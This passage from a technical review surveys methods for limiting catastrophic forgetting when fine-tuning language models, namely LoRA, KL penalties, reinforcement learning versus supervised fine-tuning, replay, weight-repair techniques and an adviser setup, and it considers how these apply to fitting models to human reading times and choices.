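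- *A dependence on the learning rate.* *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports less forgetting with LoRA even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, but more forgetting at high learning rates.

Li and colleagues compared six LoRA-type methods, tuning each separately, and found that plain LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. They did not include full fine-tuning. Developers can also add a penalty to LoRA for changes that matter for older data. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), such a penalty preserved about 4 more points of the old abilities, but stronger penalties slowed learning.

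LoRA therefore limits how much a model changes more reliably than it improves the tradeoff between learning and forgetting. Raising its rank, much like raising the learning rate, usually makes the model learn more and forget more.

### KL divergence and forgetting

A KL penalty acts on the model's output instead of its weights. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give a reason to expect this to work better. Of the quantities they tested, the KL divergence from the base model to the fine-tuned one, measured on the new task, best predicted forgetting across training methods.

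They did most of this search on a small network first trained to recognise digits and items of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone, counting any digit of the right parity as correct, so "2" was a correct answer to a picture of an 8. KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. KL divergence in the opposite direction explained 93%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%.

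In language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a much weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, or about 27% of the variation. Some models with a larger divergence had forgotten less. KL divergence may work best for comparing runs of one model on one task.

Penalising a measure that predicts forgetting well does not necessarily reduce forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train image-and-text models on five recent tasks in a row, including navigation and the analysis of financial charts. They included the usual KL penalty, which compares the models' outputs on the current task. The penalty did not reduce forgetting, and it made the new tasks harder to learn.

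Luo and colleagues argue that the penalty looks in the wrong place, because forgetting is a change in behaviour on the old tasks. They prove that

drop in the average old-task score ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

Here B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old tasks. If scores run from 0 to 1 and answers have up to 100 tokens, a divergence of 0.0002 nats per token limits the drop in score to 0.1. At 0.02 nats the limit is 1, the full range of scores, so the formula guarantees nothing. The formula is therefore useful as a guarantee only for very small changes, but it also shows that a penalty should cover prompts from the old tasks, since D is measured there.

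The two findings are compatible. Runs that change a model more on the new task may also tend to change it more elsewhere, which would make the divergence a good predictor. But a penalty on the new task's prompts suppresses change where the model has to learn something, and leaves its behavior on other prompts unconstrained. The penalty that Kiegeland and colleagues used on GPT-2 has the same weakness, since it covered only the training sentences.

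### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning, unlike supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on answers it writes itself. A program or another model scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and they attribute this to a smaller KL divergence from the original model.

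Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: A and B, which are correct, and C, which is wrong. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Reinforcement learning can raise the score only by reweighting answers that the model already produces. If it removes C and scales up the others in proportion, A gets 0.86 and B gets 0.14. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use B pushes the probability of B towards 1.

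Both models would always be right, but the KL divergence from the trained model to the base model would be ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, in the first case and ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats, in the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning reaches the correct solution with the smallest divergence in this direction.

One test of the idea trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, without any KL penalty. As scores on the new tasks rose, reinforcement learning left general benchmark scores almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially, most of all in mathematics.

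Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers and makes wrong answers less probable. To separate the effects of these two features, the team trained a model only on its own correct answers. It forgot as little as a model trained with full reinforcement learning. A model trained with a method that used wrong answers from another model forgot about as much as one trained with supervised fine-tuning. The reduction in forgetting therefore comes mainly from training the model on its own answers.

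The training algorithm seems to matter less than the answers the model is trained on. For the digit task, the team could calculate which labels would make the network fully correct with the least divergence, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning also caused less forgetting than usual, both in this study and in *Retaining by Doing*. A developer could therefore have the original model generate many answers and fine-tune it on the correct ones, provided that it sometimes succeeds.

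Joshi and colleagues doubt that a model needs to train on its own answers to limit forgetting. They repeated an earlier experiment in which supervised fine-tuning on MMLU had made Llama 3.1 8B forget much more than reinforcement learning did. When they changed the settings, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning's score on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting.

Self-distillation is an alternative to ordinary supervised fine-tuning that uses two copies of the model. One copy sees the example answer. The other writes its own answer without seeing the example, and learns to match the first copy's probabilities at each word. In a comparison of the two methods, supervised fine-tuning was highly competitive when its settings were chosen for both learning and retention. Self-distillation worked across a wider range of settings, but it too could cause heavy forgetting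 when the settings were chosen only for the new-task score.

Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried dozens of settings for each method, so it is unclear why their frontier for supervised fine-tuning was so much worse. Their language model was smaller, and the range of settings may have differed. Luo and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also cause severe forgetting, and they suspect that earlier studies used tasks too similar to what the models had already learned. Training on a model's own answers makes forgetting easier to avoid, but it doesn't seem to be necessary or sufficient.

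### Replay

Replay mixes text from the model's earlier training into the new training data, so that any damage to old abilities raises the training loss. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022. During reinforcement learning, the company kept training the model to predict text from its pretraining data, which made its scores on standard language tests fall less.

Most developers of open-weight models don't publish their pretraining data. Marek and colleagues found that a language model can write a substitute. Their objective is

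total loss = loss on the new task + λ · loss on the replayed text

where λ sets the strength of the replay. The second loss can be ordinary next-word prediction or the KL divergence from the original model. With the KL divergence, this is a KL penalty on old material, which is where Luo and colleagues say it belongs.

The team pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of general text and then fine-tuned it on mathematical text. Replay with the KL divergence caused the least forgetting of the methods they compared, and replaying text the model had generated worked as well as replaying real pretraining data. LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning, but the team used the same low learning rate for every method, which may not have suited LoRA.

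They then taught Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To get replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document. Although the model had been post-trained, it wrote passages that resembled pretraining data, such as the start of a medical paper, a discussion of Cinderella and some Python code. With a KL penalty on this text, the model learned Verilog and kept almost all of its accuracy on three tests of knowledge and science.

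Text from another developer's pretraining collection worked equally well with the KL penalty. But ordinary next-word training on the same text caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model had to learn a second new dataset. Thede and colleagues found no overall advantage with general data, which counts as replay in the strict sense only if it keeps the model's existing predictions in place.

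Replay cannot help a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained two small models, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and then trained both further to improve their Spanish. With the KL penalty, the first model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, while the second improved in one language only by getting worse in the other. Small models with very long pretraining may be the hardest to protect from this kind of loss.

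Replay needs extra computation at every step, but it also makes a high learning rate safe, so training can finish sooner overall. The main gap in the testing is that the Verilog model's knowledge tests did not cover instruction following, which specialist training often damages. Replaying only documents may not preserve a model's behaviour in conversations.

### Repair after training

Some methods work on a model that has already forgotten. The simplest, WiSE-FT, blends the two sets of weights:

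W = (1 − a) · W_original + a · W_fine-tuned

Setting a to 1 keeps the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 restores the original. Values in between give compromises between the two without further training.

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) try to separate the useful part of the change from the harmful part. Their method, DG-Hard, splits the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights into a sum of rank-1 matrices, whose sizes are given by the singular values. They take the few large components to be what the model learned and the many small ones to be noise from training, so DG-Hard removes the small ones. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median singular value. If the values were 10, 6, 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the median would be 1, and DG-Hard would keep only the first two components.

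They fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, separately on each of seven tasks and tested every resulting model on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 results, 30 fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least 3. A repair should reverse the falls and keep the rises, whereas returning to the original model would undo both. The LoRA row shows models trained with LoRA from the start.

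| Method | Damage repaired or avoided | Gains on other benchmarks kept | Accuracy on the trained task kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DG-Hard | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
| WiSE-FT | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |
| LoRA | 85.8% | 4.7% | 94.9% |

The last column makes every method look better than it is, because it gives a share of the whole score, not of the improvement. If fine-tuning had raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, keeping 97.3% of that score would leave 77.8%, or 89% of the gain. LoRA avoided the most damage but had almost none of the side benefits, as one would expect from a method that works mainly by changing the model less.

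WiSE-FT did far worse in the FINCH experiments, where it lowered the general scores by 15.7 and 20.2 points on the fictional authors, more than standard fine-tuning did. Blending the fine-tuned model with the original should normally reduce the damage, so the team may have started from a more aggressively trained model when they looked for the best new-task score.

*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a small side network that corrects the model's final representation. A gate adjusts how much of the correction to apply based on the prompt, ideally all of it for general prompts and none for prompts in the specialist field. Another network generates the side network for a new fine-tuned model by comparing that model's activations with the base model's on 150 general prompts.

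The repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' average general score and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' specialist score. All of them had been fine-tuned with LoRA, so a developer who can reliably tell general prompts from specialist ones could more simply switch off the added matrices for the general prompts.

### The fine-tuned model as an adviser

Tang and colleagues, whose 19 specialist models had lost 33 points on average, use each specialist alongside the original model. The specialist answers first. The original model then receives the question and this answer, can correct concrete errors, and writes the final reply.

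The combination kept 92.0% of the specialist gains on average and recovered 94.2% of the general losses. It scored 53.8% on the AIME competition problems, 2.2 points below the mathematics specialists, and 69.8% on the instruction-following test IFEval, 1.5 points below the original models. It could also solve tasks that neither model could solve alone, such as estimating the nutrients in a meal and replying in the user's language.

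Two models must answer every question, one after the other, and the original model must be good enough to use the fine-tuned model's advice. On mathematics problems with format rules, the combination remained 7.5 points below the original model when both models had 7 billion parameters, but only 1.8 points below with 32 billion. The adviser can come from a different model family. Advice from a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B reduced the average error of Gemini 3.5 Flash on nutrition from 17.4 to 14.1.

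### Options for psychometric objectives

Researchers have tried several of these methods with human data. Kiegeland and colleagues used a KL penalty when fine-tuning towards reading times. Centaur was fine-tuned with LoRA, as were the smaller models trained on the same choices and one of the brain-tuned speech models. Cloze Distillation kept next-word prediction in the loss, which resembles replay, except that it used the same passages instead of text from earlier training. None of these studies plotted the full trade-off between fit to human data and general ability.

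A lower learning rate would be the easiest method to test. FINCH's argument also carries over in part. In the reading-time objective, the gradient with respect to the surprisals of N words has a size of

2 · |b₁| · √(loss / N)

so it too grows with the square root of the loss. But most of the variation in reading times is noise, and the loss barely falls. If it went from 4,000 to 3,972, as in the rough calculation for GPT-2 large, FINCH would raise the rate by less than half a percent. It would behave almost like a fixed learning rate.

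Reinforcement learning suits these objectives poorly. Reading times exist only for texts that people have read, so there are none for sentences that a model generates. A model could be rewarded for matching a person's recorded choices, but this would train the wrong behaviour. If 70% of people choose the left-hand option, a model that always chooses left matches them 70% of the time, while one that chooses left 70% of the time matches them only 58% of the time. The first model would receive more reward, although the second represents people better.

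Replay looks most promising for data like Centaur's, because the transcripts' unusual format leaves little conflict between learning to predict choices and preserving predictions for other text. Oh and Gobet's smaller models, most of which got worse at mathematics, would be a good test of this. Fitting reading times does conflict with preserving those predictions, because reading times are measured on ordinary text. A strong penalty would stop average surprisal from drifting, but it would also resist the changes that make the model's surprisal better match reading times.

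Blending GPT-2's original and fine-tuned weights in different proportions would take minutes and give a curve of reading-time fit against perplexity. DG-Hard could also work on GPT-2, but not on a LoRA model such as Centaur. Most singular values of a low-rank update are zero, so their median and the cut-off based on it are also zero, and the method removes nothing.

The adviser method doesn't suit reading research, because it passes on text and reading research needs probabilities. A researcher who wants human-like surprisals for an experiment can instead take them from the fine-tuned model and use the original for everything else. With LoRA, storing both models takes only one set of weights plus a small file. Protection against forgetting matters only when a single model has to produce human-like surprisals and do other work.
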